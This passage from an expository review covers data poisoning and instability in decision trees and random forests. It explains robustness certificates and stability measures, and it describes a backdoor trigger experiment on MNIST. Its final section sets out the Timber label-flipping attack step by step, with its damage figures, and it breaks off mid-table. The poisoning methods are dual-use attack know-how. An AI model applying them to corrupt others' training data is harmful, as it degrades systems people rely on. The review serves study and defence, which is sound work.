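# Data poisoning of decision trees and the stability of models under altered training data

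## Decision trees, data poisoning and what robustness to it means

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoner acts while the data is being collected, and the attack may affect any later prediction. In the better-known kind of attack, someone alters an input to a finished model, such as a few pixels of a photograph. The first examples of poisoning came from computer security. A survey of attacks by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates them to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. The obvious route for an attacker is data that strangers contribute, such as crowdsourced labels, files in a public repository or the web text used to train large language models.

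A decision tree sorts an input through a sequence of yes/no tests and predicts the majority label of the training points that reached the same end node. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, give several reasons for studying poisoning on these models. Trees are widely used, both alone and as parts of larger models, and their training usually involves no randomness. They also have a long-standing reputation for instability, meaning that small changes in the data can produce quite different trees. And because a tree's prediction is based on a count of labels, one can work out by hand what a single training point contributes to it.

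### Growing a tree

Training begins with a set T of examples, each pairing an input x (a list of feature values, such as age and income) with a label y. At the root of the tree, the learning algorithm tries many candidate splits, which are yes/no tests such as "age ≤ 40", and keeps the one that best separates the labels. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but all those between two neighbouring values in the data divide the examples the same way, so the algorithm only needs to try one per gap, usually the midpoint.

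Ranking the candidates requires a measure of how mixed the labels at a node are, its impurity. Two measures are standard. If pᵢ is the share of the node's points that have label i, then

Gini impurity = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Both are zero when all the labels agree and largest when the labels are evenly mixed. Gini impurity is also the chance that two random draws from the node, with replacement, have different labels; with two labels it reduces to 2p(1 − p). The classic algorithm CART uses Gini impurity, while ID3 and C4.5 use entropy. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, treat both as members of one family, the concave functions of p that are symmetric around one half and fall to zero at either end. (They write Gini impurity as 4p(1 − p), which doubles every value and leaves the ranking of splits alone.)

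A split φ divides T into the points that pass the test, T_φ, and those that fail it, T_¬φ. Its score is the impurity of the two sides, each weighted by its size:

score(T, φ) = |T_φ| · impurity(T_φ) + |T_¬φ| · impurity(T_¬φ)

The learning algorithm picks the test with the lowest score. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with thirteen points on a line, at the integers 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4 and 11 to 14 are black and the other seven are white. The test x ≤ 10 puts seven white and two black points on one side and four black points on the other, for a Gini score of 9 × 2 × 7/9 × 2/9, or about 3.1. Raising the threshold to 11 moves a third black point to the side with the white points and raises the score to 4.2. (The paper prints 3.2, but its formula gives 4.2.) Entropy ranks the two tests in the same order, with scores of about 6.9 and 8.8.

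The algorithm then repeats the search on each side. It stops splitting when it reaches a preset depth, when all the points at a node have the same label, or when no test divides the remaining points. The end nodes are called leaves, and each leaf predicts the majority label of its training points. In the example, with only one split allowed, a new input of 5 falls in a leaf with seven white points and two black ones, so the tree predicts white.

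This procedure is greedy, meaning it chooses the best single split at each node and never revises it, because searching all possible sequences of splits would take far too long. As a result, when two candidate splits near the root score almost equally, the choice between them affects every split below it.

In practice, people often combine many trees. A random forest trains trees independently on varied samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. The samples are usually drawn by bagging, which Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) analyse for learning algorithms of any kind in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*. Bagging draws N points with replacement from a training set of N points. A given point is missing from a given sample with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, about 37 per cent, so one poisoned point appears in the samples for about 63 per cent of the trees. Boosted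 trees, as in the widely used software XGBoost, are trained in sequence. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds their outputs together, so a change in an early tree changes the errors that all the later ones are fitted to.

### What an attacker can do, want and know

Someone with access to training data can insert, remove, replace or relabel points. Relabelling alone is called label flipping. Anyone who can keep records from reaching a database can in effect remove points, and a survey that skips poor neighbourhoods does the same without malice. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, use the same mathematics for deliberate and accidental removal, since the prediction depends on how the data differ, not why.

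Attackers also work under limits. In a clean-label attack they can alter the inputs but not the labels, perhaps because someone else does the labelling. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who may shift each feature of a point by at most a fixed amount from one who may replace the point with any other. Both attackers have a poisoning budget, which is the maximum number of training points they may alter, given as a count n or as a fraction of the data.

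An attacker's crudest aim is to lower the model's accuracy across the board. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one input or a handful of them. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data so that the resulting model approves that one loan. In its experiments with linear classifiers on handwritten digits, changing two labels among thousands could make a classifier read one 0 as a 4. A third aim is to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. This requires access twice, first to put the trigger into the training data and later to put it into the input.

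Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the finished model. NIST classes everything in between as gray-box. The attacker whom Gupta and colleagues study knows only the family of models that the victim will choose from. These differences matter a great deal when designing an attack, but they do not affect the definition of robustness below. That definition covers every training set that the budget allows, so it includes any changes an attacker could make within the budget, whether through knowledge or luck.

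### The perturbed set and pointwise robustness

Let T be the training set in hand. The perturbed set Δ(T) contains all the training sets that lie within the poisoning budget of T, and T itself is one of them. Its contents depend on the kind of alteration:

- removal of up to n points: every T′ ⊆ T with |T \ T′| ≤ n
- insertion of up to n points: every T′ ⊇ T with |T′ \ T| ≤ n
- flipping of up to n labels: every T′ with the same inputs as T and at most n different labels
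- replacement of up to n points: every T′ = (T \ S) ∪ S′, where S and S′ have the same size, at most n, and S′ may contain anything

The number of possible training sets grows quickly. For the thirteen points above and up to two removals, there are 78 + 13 + 1 = 92. For a thousand points and up to ten removals, there are about 10²³, far too many to train a tree on each. With two labels, flipping gives the same counts as removal, since each choice of points to relabel yields one new set. Insertion gives infinitely many sets if at least one feature can take any real value.

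An attacker can alter the training data more with a budget of label flips than with an equal budget of insertions or removals. Each flip counts as two changes instead of one, because it amounts to removing a point and inserting it again with the other label. Meyer and colleagues tried to prove robustness for trees trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among criminal defendants. With a budget of 0.4 per cent of the training data, they succeeded for 45.3 per cent of the test cases against insertions and 20.6 per cent against flips. Their method can fail to recognise a robust prediction, so both true shares may be higher.

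Now let L be the learning algorithm, L(T) the model it produces from T, and L(T)(x) that model's prediction for an input x. The prediction for x is pointwise robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

A proof that this holds for a stated budget is a certificate. An equivalent way to put the matter is to ask for the smallest number r of alterations that changes the prediction; the prediction is then robust for every budget up to r − 1. (Some authors use the word "robustness" for r and others for r − 1, which can confuse a comparison of published figures.)

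The property is local to one input and one training set, so another input may have quite a different r. A robust prediction can also be wrong, since the trees trained on every set in Δ(T) may all give x the same wrong label. The definition assumes that L(T)(x) is a single value, so ties need a fixed rule. Drews and colleagues cautiously count every tied outcome as possible.

### Past and future insertions

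The most common worry is that an attacker has added points to the training data. Drews and colleagues define their perturbed set by removing points because they consider an attack that has already happened. Suppose that up to n of the points in T came from an attacker and nobody knows which. The clean training set is T minus those points, so it is one of the subsets in Δ(T). If training on each of these subsets gives the same prediction for x, then the attacker's points made no difference to that prediction. This holds whatever the attacker inserted, because those points are now in T and the finite list of subsets covers every case.

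Someone who trusts T today but fears future insertions has a harder problem. The relevant training sets are now the supersets of T, and the new points can have any features and any label, so a certificate against n past insertions does not cover n future ones. The new points can coincide with x or create a threshold that no earlier data would have suggested. It still helps that a leaf depends on its inputs only through counts. If c of the s points at a node have a certain label, then after up to m insertions at that node the label's share lies between c/(s + m) and (c + m)/(s + m), whatever the new points' features. Meyer and colleagues build on such intervals to prove robustness over infinite perturbed sets. Sosnin and colleagues, who study neural networks, keep the problem manageable by confining the substituted points to a bounded region, which can be the whole input space if the features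 have natural limits.

The direction makes no difference with flips, because if a set is n flips away from T, then T is n flips away from that set. Replacement is also symmetric, but here even the question about the past is hard, because the attacker has overwritten the original points, which could have been anything.

### One leaf, and the split above it

Suppose a leaf has 21 training points, 12 labelled "yes" and 9 labelled "no", so the tree predicts "yes" for every input that reaches it. Flipping one label from "yes" to "no" leaves 11 against 10, and the prediction stands. A second flip makes it 10 against 11, and the prediction changes. Changing the prediction takes more removals than flips, because a removal takes a vote from one side without adding one to the other. Removing three "yes" points produces a tie at 9 each, and removing a fourth puts "no" ahead, 9 to 8. Inserting "no" points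 likewise produces a tie after three and a change after four. In general, if the majority label leads by g votes, ⌊g/2⌋ + 1 flips change the prediction, while g removals or insertions produce a tie and g + 1 change it.

These numbers are small compared with a whole dataset, since two flips among 10,000 training points affect only 0.02 per cent of them. Some leaves are even less stable. Drews and colleagues could prove almost nothing about trees with a single split on Iris, a well-known dataset of flower measurements, because one leaf was divided evenly between two species and one changed point could decide every prediction made there. A second level of splits divided that leaf further and made the predictions more stable, so a deeper tree is not always more fragile.

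The calculation so far assumes that the same 21 points always reach the leaf. An attacker can also change which points reach it by changing the split above. An invented example has 27 training points with two yes/no features, A and B, and a tree that may use only one split.

| Features of the point | Label yes | Label no |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 8 |
| A only | 4 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 5 |

Splitting on A puts the first two rows in one leaf, with the same 12 against 9 as before, and the other rows in a second leaf, with 1 against 5. The Gini score is 10.29 + 1.67 = 11.95. Splitting on B gives leaves of 9 against 13 and 4 against 1, with a score of 10.64 + 1.60 = 12.24. The algorithm therefore splits on A, which has the lower score, and the tree predicts yes for an input that has both features.

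Removing the single no in the "A only" row strengthens the yes majority in the old leaf to 12 against 8. But it also lowers the score of A to 11.27, and lowers the score of B further, to 10.64, because B's smaller leaf is now pure. The algorithm therefore splits on B instead. An input with both features lands in the leaf with 9 yes and 13 no, so the prediction changes to no. One removal is enough to change the prediction, although the count in the old leaf suggested four were needed. Relabelling the same point as a yes has the same effect, so one flip is enough where the count suggested two.

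The margin in the leaf is therefore only an upper limit on the number of alterations a prediction can withstand. A deeper tree can change in more ways, because a different split near the root changes which points reach every later split. Removing points can also create new candidate thresholds. If the point at 4 is removed from between 3 and 7, the midpoint 5 becomes a candidate. A certificate has to account for every split that the learner could choose on some set in Δ(T). Drews and colleagues do this with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a whole collection of inputs at once.

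### Error, stability and structure

Three other requirements resemble pointwise robustness, and discussions of "robust" or "stable" trees do not always keep them apart.

In its most familiar sense, robustness to poisoning means that the average error stays low after the training data are altered. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees on 8,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. When they gave a random 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels, accuracy on 2,000 test images fell from 94.75 to 94.00 per cent, a net loss of 15 images. By this measure the forest is very robust. Starting again from the clean data, they then stamped a small white square on 5 per cent of the training images and relabelled those images as 0. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 94.80 per cent, slightly above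 the result for clean training data, but the forest classified every test image of another digit as 0 when it bore the square.

A low average error does not protect any particular input. Even if the error is guaranteed to stay below 6 per cent on every set in Δ(T), the attacker can choose where the errors fall. The same limitation applies to the bound on average error that Blanc and colleagues prove for standard tree learners under nasty noise, a model in which an adversary sees the sample and replaces any chosen fraction of it with arbitrary points. Pointwise robustness for many inputs, however, does limit how much the average error can rise. If it holds for all but a share ρ of the test inputs, no attack within the budget can raise the error on the whole test set by more than ρ, because the predictions for the rest cannot change. The error itself may still be high if it was high before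 the attack. Robustness on unmarked images also does not protect against a backdoor, because an image with the square on it is a different input and needs its own certificate.

The second requirement is algorithmic stability, which means that the trained model should change little when one training point is removed or replaced. The idea comes from learning theory, which uses it mainly to bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines several versions. Hypothesis stability limits the expected change in the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) at a random test point, averaged over random training sets. Error stability limits the change in the average loss. Uniform stability is the strictest version and implies the other two. It requires that the loss change by at most β for every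 training set, every removed point and every test point. Replacing a point instead of removing it then changes the loss by at most 2β.

Uniform stability is useless for plain labels. The loss is either 0 or 1, so β must also be 0 or 1, and Bousquet and Elisseeff note that β = 0 means the algorithm returns the same function whatever the data. Theorists therefore apply uniform stability to a numerical score whose sign gives the label, which can give pointwise robustness. If removing one point never changes the score by more than β, then removing n points never changes it by more than nβ, so the label of x cannot change when its score is further than nβ from zero. A single tree has no useful β of this kind, because one changed split can move x from a leaf that is nearly all yes to one that is nearly all no.

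Without the margin, stable probabilities do not guarantee a stable label for any model. Soloff and colleagues stress that arbitrarily small changes in predicted probabilities can change the predicted label, because choosing the largest probability is a discontinuous operation. In a leaf with 500 yes and 499 no, flipping one yes to no lowers the share of yes by a tenth of a percentage point and changes the prediction. *Stable and Fair Classification* (2019) defines stability directly for labels, as a limit on the probability that two training sets differing in one example lead to different predictions. For a uniformly stable score, that probability is no greater than the chance that the score falls in a narrow band around zero. A targeted attacker will look for an input inside that band, even though most inputs may lie well outside it.

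Stability guarantees that average over the training points have a similar problem. Soloff and colleagues use a theorem that makes bagging stable for any data and any underlying algorithm. With 1,000 training points, two labels and averaging over random halves of the data, the theorem implies that at most about 5 per cent of the points could each move the vector of predicted probabilities by 0.1 or more if dropped. This is reassuring for someone worried about accidents in the data, but an attacker may target those 50 points instead of dropping points at random. Pointwise robustness concerns only one input and the neighbours of one training set, so it does not imply algorithmic stability in the strict sense, which must hold for all inputs and all training sets.

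The third requirement is that the tree itself stay the same. If every test and leaf label is unchanged, so is every prediction, and pointwise robustness follows for all inputs. If only the tests are unchanged, predictions can still change, as the two flips in the 12-to-9 leaf showed. Predictions can also stay the same when the tree changes. In the 27-point example, the removal replaces the tree's only test with another, yet an input with feature A alone still gets yes and an input with B alone still gets no. According to Drews and colleagues, much of the older research on unstable trees treats a tree as a set of rules for people to read and looks for conditions under which the rules stay the same. For that purpose, a changed test is a failure even when no prediction changes.

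## How much a tree changes when part of its training data is replaced

Much of the research on unstable trees involves no attacker. For example, a hospital trains a tree on its patient records, then trains a new one after collecting more records. Doctors who had come to trust the first tree find that the second uses different splits, even though the two may be about equally accurate.

### How trees got their reputation

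Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, did much to popularize the term "unstable" for trees. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces. He listed CART and neural networks as unstable. The only well-known stable methods he could name were ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its coefficients small, and nearest-neighbour prediction. He was concerned about instability's effect on accuracy. Anyone who trains models of several sizes must choose one using noisy estimates of their errors, and an unstable method makes those estimates noisier, so the choice is often poor. The paper's calculations and simulations concern linear regression, so they do not measure how unstable CART is. Breiman recommended averaging over many models but warned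 that this was "not a panacea", and he left open whether a more stable single-tree version of CART exists.

Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, studied a tree's splits instead of its predictions. They defined the relative sensitivity of two splits as the smallest change in the data that could make the better one inferior. This is similar to r, the smallest number of alterations that changes a prediction, but it applies to the choice between two splits. When the sensitivity is low, that choice is close to arbitrary. Li (2001), in a dissertation of the same title, also proposed using a tree's sensitivity to judge how far to trust its rules and how long they are likely to last.

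An invented example shows how much a tree's predictions change when its split changes. The training data has 20 points, ten labelled yes and ten no, and the tree is allowed one split. Split A gets two points wrong, one on each side. Split B gets three other points wrong, two of them yes and one no. The two yes points that B gets wrong are then removed, one at a time.

| Training set | Split | Yes/no among points that pass | Yes/no among points that fail | Gini score |
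|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 points | A | 9/1 | 1/9 | 3.60 |
| All 20 points | B | 8/1 | 2/9 | 5.05 |
| One removed | A | 8/1 | 1/9 | 3.58 |
| One removed | B | 8/1 | 1/9 | 3.58 |
| Two removed | A | 7/1 | 1/9 | 3.55 |
| Two removed | B | 8/1 | 0/9 | 1.78 |

The first removal produces a tie, and the second makes B the winner. The root now tests a different feature, perhaps blood pressure instead of age, and a doctor would call it a different tree. But the predictions change much less. With two labels, A and B can disagree about a point only if one of them misclassifies it, so they disagree on 2 + 3 = 5 of the original 20 points and agree on the other 15.

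By the same reasoning, the share of cases on which any two trees disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two trees that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time agree on at least 90 per cent of cases, however different they look, while two that are each wrong 30 per cent of the time could disagree on 60 per cent. *Improving Stability of Decision Trees* (Maimon and Minkov, 2002) adopts an older definition of stability that counts only this agreement, and by that measure the example scores 75 per cent.

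### A distance between two trees

To measure the change in the tree itself, *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) describes a tree as a collection of paths, one for each leaf. A path records the range of each feature that leads to the leaf, and the leaf's label. It doesn't record the order of the tests, so two trees that apply the same tests in a different order count as identical.

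For two paths p and q, let u and l be the upper and lower ends of a numerical feature's range on each path, and R the width of that feature's full range. For a feature with C categories, let m be the number of categories that only one of the two paths admits. The distance between the paths is

d(p, q) = Σ (|u_p − u_q| + |l_p − l_q|) / 2R + Σ m / C + λ · [1 if the labels differ, otherwise 0]

The first sum covers the numerical features and the second the categorical ones. The constant λ sets how much a changed label matters. Setting it to 2D, where D is the maximum depth, gives labels and ranges equal weight.

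To compare two trees, the method pairs each path in the smaller tree with a different path in the larger one so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each leftover path adds a penalty equal to the share of a feature's range that the path covers, summed over the features it tests. A linear program finds the best pairing quickly. Bertsimas and Digalakis then divide the total by 2ᴰ(2D + λ), an upper bound on the distance between two trees of depth D, and report the result as a percentage.

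In the 20-point example, if A and B test different numerical features, each at the middle of its range, the two "yes" paths differ by half a range on each feature. This contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the two "no" paths contribute another 0.5, for a total of 1. With D = 1 and λ = 2 the bound is 8, so the distance is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. If A had kept its feature and moved its threshold by 7 per cent of the range, the distance would have been about 0.9 per cent.

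The measure does not account for where the data lie. Moving a threshold across an empty stretch of a feature's range counts in full, though it changes no prediction for any patient on record, while a tiny move through a dense cluster hardly counts, even if it changes many predictions. The measure was not designed to show how many predictions have changed, and it is a poor guide to that number.

### Moved thresholds and replaced patients

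Bertsimas and Digalakis ran two experiments on six medical datasets, which range from 569 breast tumour samples to 35,954 patients with spleen injuries. In one experiment, they kept the training data fixed. They trained a tree, multiplied each threshold by a random factor and measured the distance between the original and altered trees, repeating this 100 times per dataset. When thresholds could move by up to 10 per cent, the mean distance was 1.5 per cent. It rose linearly to 12.5 per cent when they could move by up to 100 per cent. The distance formula adds up differences between thresholds, so the rise should be roughly linear. The experiment therefore checks the distance measure but doesn't show how far new data would move a threshold.

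In the other experiment, Bertsimas and Digalakis shuffled each dataset and trained a tree on the first half. They then replaced a fifth or more of those training points with the same number from the second half, retrained, and measured the new tree's distance from the original. They increased the share in steps until they had replaced every point, and ran the procedure ten times per dataset. The mean distance tended to rise with the share replaced, but it fell at some steps.

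The distances were low throughout, largely because of the scaling, so the low percentages are not evidence that the trees barely changed. Bertsimas and Digalakis divided by the bound for the deepest tree their tuning procedure could have chosen, even when the actual trees were much shallower. With λ = 2D, the bound is 256 for depth 4 and 196,608 for depth 12, so the choice of depth alone can make the same difference between two trees look 768 times smaller.

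Bertsimas and Digalakis attribute the uneven rise to the instability of trees, which is a plausible explanation for a single run. When two splits are nearly tied, one batch of new patients can tip the choice to the rival and the next can tip it back, bringing the tree closer to the original. The tuning procedure also chose the tree's size afresh each time, so whole levels could appear or vanish. But the results are averages, and an average over enough runs could rise steadily even if each run rose unevenly. With only ten runs on each of six very different datasets, some of the dips may be due to chance. The experiment also replaced at least a fifth of the training points each time, drawing the replacements at random from the same source, so it doesn't show what a handful of well-chosen changes would do.

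### Choosing a typical tree

The same paper proposes a way to get a stable tree without changing the learning algorithm. It trains many trees and picks one that resembles the rest:

1. Set aside a random part of the training data and train a first batch of trees on repeated samples from it, with maximum depths from 3 to 12 and various minimum leaf sizes.
2. Train a second batch in the same way on all the training data.
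3. For each tree in the second batch, compute its mean distance from the first batch and its accuracy on held-out patients.
4. Discard every tree that another one matches or beats on both counts, with at least one strict improvement, and choose among the rest.

On average, about five trees remain after the last step. Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

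Bertsimas and Digalakis illustrate their method on 930 sarcoma patients, training a tree on half the data and then on all of it. With ordinary tuning, the tree shrank from four levels to two and from five features to two, and the distance between the two trees was 11.21 per cent. With their method, both trees used the same features and one threshold moved by about 7 per cent of its range, so the distance was only 0.18 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from one dataset and one split of the patients.

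Across all six datasets, the most stable of the surviving trees had a mean distance of 2.51 per cent from the first batch, against 4.06 per cent for the most accurate one. This 38 per cent improvement came with a fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.763, or 4.6 per cent. The method selects the stable tree for its closeness to the first batch, so the 38 per cent reflects the selection criterion and does not measure change after a later retraining. The loss of AUC may be overstated, because the paper's description allows the same held-out patients to be used for choosing the most accurate tree and for scoring it, which would inflate that tree's AUC. The stable tree had a higher mean AUC than the tree from ordinary tuning on three of the six datasets. The paper calls this strict dominance, which is too strong, but the result does suggest that a hospital need not give up much accuracy for a more stable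 tree.

### Do larger trees change less?

The stable trees in that study also had 22 per cent fewer nodes than the most accurate ones. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019), in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression*, conclude instead that larger and more balanced trees are more stable. They study hypothesis stability and argue that, for a tree with v leaves, removing one training point changes the loss by at most 1/v on average.

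The proof assumes that a removed point belonged to one leaf, so only test points that reach that leaf can get a different prediction. In a tree with v leaves, the probability of reaching it is 1/v on average. The bound is 1/2 for a tree with a single split and 1/64 for a balanced tree with 64 leaves.

This reasoning assumes that the splits stay fixed. In the 20-point example, both removed points were in A's "yes" leaf, but two of the five changed predictions are for points in A's "no" leaf. If the learner breaks the tie after the first removal in favour of A, the second removal alone causes these changes. Five changes in 20 is still below the bound of 1/2, so the example refutes the reasoning but does not disprove the bound. In a tree with 64 leaves, though, a change at the root could alter far more than 1/64 of the predictions.

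The average of 1/v is also too low for most trees, even with fixed splits. If a share Pₖ of the data falls in leaf k, a random training point and a random test point land in the same leaf with probability Σ Pₖ². This equals 1/v when every leaf holds the same share of the data and is larger otherwise. For two leaves with 90 and 10 per cent of the data, the probability is 0.82, while 1/v is 0.5.

Arsov and colleagues offer supporting measurements from artificial data with 20 training points. The change in loss falls from 0.048 at 8 leaves to 0.042 at 64 and 0.026 at 256. But 20 points can fill at most 20 leaves, and the proof requires v to be no larger than the number of training points. If these numbers were upper limits on the leaves, the last three settings allowed the same trees, and something else produced the decline. From 64 leaves on, the measured values also exceed the supposed bound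 of 1/v, which is 0.016 at 64 leaves.

It is often reasonable to assume that splits stay fixed when one point changes in a large dataset. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, a 2025 paper on updating boosted trees in place, found that adding or deleting a single point usually left a node's best split unchanged, on datasets with 15,000 to 2.5 million training points. Even then, size alone does not determine whether a tree is stable. A larger tree confines the damage to fewer inputs, but for an input that reaches the affected leaf, a small leaf is often worse because fewer changed points can overturn its majority. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates variation within leaves from variation caused by changes in the tree's structure, and recommends pruning, among other remedies, to reduce the structural part.

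### Trees designed to stay the same

Attempts to build the single stable tree that Breiman asked about go back at least to Last and colleagues, who made every node on a level test the same feature and used significance tests to decide whether to split. Their trees were reasonably accurate, and more compact and stable than those of the combined methods they compared. *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* (Hara and Yoshida, 2023) presents a learning algorithm designed to keep the average change in the tree low when the data changes slightly.

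Another approach is to use an oblique tree, which tests a weighted sum of features, so new data can shift the weights slightly instead of swapping one feature for another. *COMNETS* (2025), a paper on choosing between radios in networks of small devices, trained such a tree on 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its data with an optimiser called TAO. The layout stayed the same and the weights moved slightly. However, TAO improves the tests of an existing tree instead of growing a new one, which partly explains the unchanged layout.

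Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, trains the new tree with a penalty on splits that change the feature ranges explaining the old tree's correct predictions. Suzuki updated trees from 500 to 1,000 training points on ten datasets, with 100 random divisions of each. A small penalty made the explanations more consistent while keeping most of the accuracy gained from the new data, and a large one increased consistency further but lost more of that gain. The penalty also made the new tree more likely to be right where the old one had been. If the old data were corrupted, however, the penalty helps to preserve what the tree learned from bad labels, because "correct" means agreement with the recorded labels.

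Most measures of structural change still apply only to single trees. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) extend such measures to models that sum separate effects of one or two features, and measure how far each effect moves after an update. On three car insurance datasets, keeping the tuning settings fixed between updates was one of the strategies that could make models substantially more stable with a negligible loss of performance. Bertsimas and Digalakis tuned each tree separately in their replacement experiment, so some of the change they recorded may have come from the tuning rather than the new patients.

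## An attack that flips labels to damage random forests

Bertsimas and Digalakis replaced patients at random, but an attacker can choose which points to change. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2025) present what they describe as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for decision trees. The attack, Timber, flips training labels to lower the accuracy of a tree or a random forest.

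### Searching without a gradient

The parameters of a neural network or linear classifier usually change smoothly with its training data, so an attacker can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction to move a training point to raise the retrained model's error fastest. The attacker moves the point slightly in that direction and repeats the calculation.

This fails on trees because their predictions change in jumps. In the 27-point example from the first section, removing the single no in the "A only" row changed a prediction from yes to no. If an attacker gradually lowers that point's weight from 1 to 0, the prediction stays at yes until the weight reaches about 0.6, where the two splits tie, and then jumps to no. Everywhere else the gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use it to find the jump.

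The attacker therefore has to try flips and see what they do. Trying every combination would take far too long, so a greedy search tries one flip at a time:

1. Flip each of the n labels in turn, train a tree on each altered dataset and measure its accuracy.
2. Keep the flip that lowers accuracy the most.
3. Repeat until the budget of k flips runs out.

This requires training n × k trees, or 2.5 million for n = 5,000 points and k = 500 flips. Ending each round at the first flip that lowers accuracy at all would reduce the total to 250,000 trees if each round tried a tenth of the points on average.

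A greedy search can also miss flips that work only in combination. In the leaf with 12 yes and 9 no, the first flip changes no prediction and the second changes all of them, so a search that scores each flip separately gives the first no value. When no flip lowers accuracy, Calzavara and colleagues make the one that raises it least, since it may make a later flip effective. The damage the search finds is still only a lower limit on what the budget allows.

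### Retraining only the affected sub-tree

Timber speeds up the greedy search by not retraining the parts of the tree that a flip cannot change. Flipping one label among thousands rarely changes the split at the root. It is more likely to change a split further down, where there are fewer points, but retraining there also takes less computation.

The algorithm first marks, at each node, the points whose flip would leave that node's split unchanged, which Calzavara and colleagues call the node's stable points. A split's quality depends only on how many points of each label fall on each side, so there are four kinds of flip for any given split: a positive or a negative label, on the left or the right. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to test the points one by one.

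The paper illustrates this with a split that puts four positive points and one negative point on the left, and two positive and four negative on the right. Its information gain, the node's entropy minus the weighted average entropy of the two sides, is 0.16. On the left, flipping a positive point lowers the gain to 0.05, and flipping the negative point raises it to 0.44. On the right, flipping a positive point raises the gain to 0.31, and flipping a negative point lowers it to 0.07. Timber computes these four values for every candidate split while it grows the tree, without going through the data again.

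It then compares the winning split with each rival. Points that have the same label and lie on the same side of both splits all have the same effect when flipped. In the 27-point example there are six such groups. (The scores below use Gini impurity, as before. Timber uses entropy, but the method is the same.)

| Label to flip | Points in group | Score of A after one flip | Score of B after one flip | Split chosen |
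|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, yes | 8 | 12.14 | 11.78 | B |
| A and B, no | 8 | 11.57 | 12.51 | A |
| A only, yes | 4 | 12.14 | 13.04 | A |
| A only, no | 1 | 11.57 | 10.64 | B |
| B only, yes | 1 | 10.29 | 11.78 | A |
| B only, no | 5 | 12.95 | 12.51 | B |

The original split was A, so 13 of the points are stable and 14 are not. The unstable share is high because the dataset is tiny and the two splits were nearly tied.

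In the second step, Timber tests each flip by following the point down from the root to the first node where it is not stable, then retraining only the sub-tree that starts there. In one of the paper's examples, a flip does not change the root's split but changes the split at its left child. That child holds 400 of the 1,000 training points, so Timber retrains on those 400. If the point is stable at every node, only its leaf needs updating. This gives the same tree as full retraining, because the splits above the sub-tree and the points in the other branches are unchanged. Timber therefore does the same damage as the plain greedy search, usually in less time.

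The marks also show how much retraining each point would require, measured as the share of the training set in the first node where the point is not stable. In the last example this share is 0.4. A faster version of Timber sorts the points by this share, tries the smallest first and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy. After each accepted flip, both versions update the tree and its marks before the next round.

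To attack a random forest, Timber marks each tree separately and averages each point's cost across the trees. It measures the effect of a label flip by the accuracy of the whole forest.

### Running times and damage

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attack on four tabular datasets with two labels each: Musk2 (molecules that are or are not musks), Wine, Spambase (emails) and Breast Cancer. The datasets range from 569 examples in Breast Cancer to 6,598 in Musk2, and 80 per cent of each was used for training. The forests were small, with 7 trees for Musk2 and 14 or 15 for the others. They were trained without bootstrap sampling, the random draws that would have kept each poisoned point away from some of the trees. The attacker knew everything about the training and flipped between 1 and 10 per cent of all training labels, choosing only examples from the positive class.

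These are the times needed to flip 10 per cent of the labels, using 16 parallel threads and a limit of ten hours:

| Dataset | Full search, plain | Full search, Timber | Early stopping, plain | Early stopping, Timber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | over 10 h | 1 h 41 min | 3 h 8 min | 29 min |
| Wine | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 24 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 1 h 12 min | 15 min |
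| Breast Cancer | 2 min 38 s | 3 min 23 s | 55 s | 37 s |

Timber saves more time when the flips take effect further down the tree. In the early-stopping runs, more than 60 per cent of the points in Musk2 and Spambase required retraining on less than half the training set on average, compared with fewer than 30 per cent in Wine. Breast Cancer is so small that, in the full search, marking the points took more time than it saved.

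The main measure of damage was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model identifies). The table shows the scores after the attacker flipped 10 per cent of the labels, with and without two defences.

| Dataset | Clean data | Version of Timber | No defence | Relabelling by neighbours | Voting |
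|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | Full search | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
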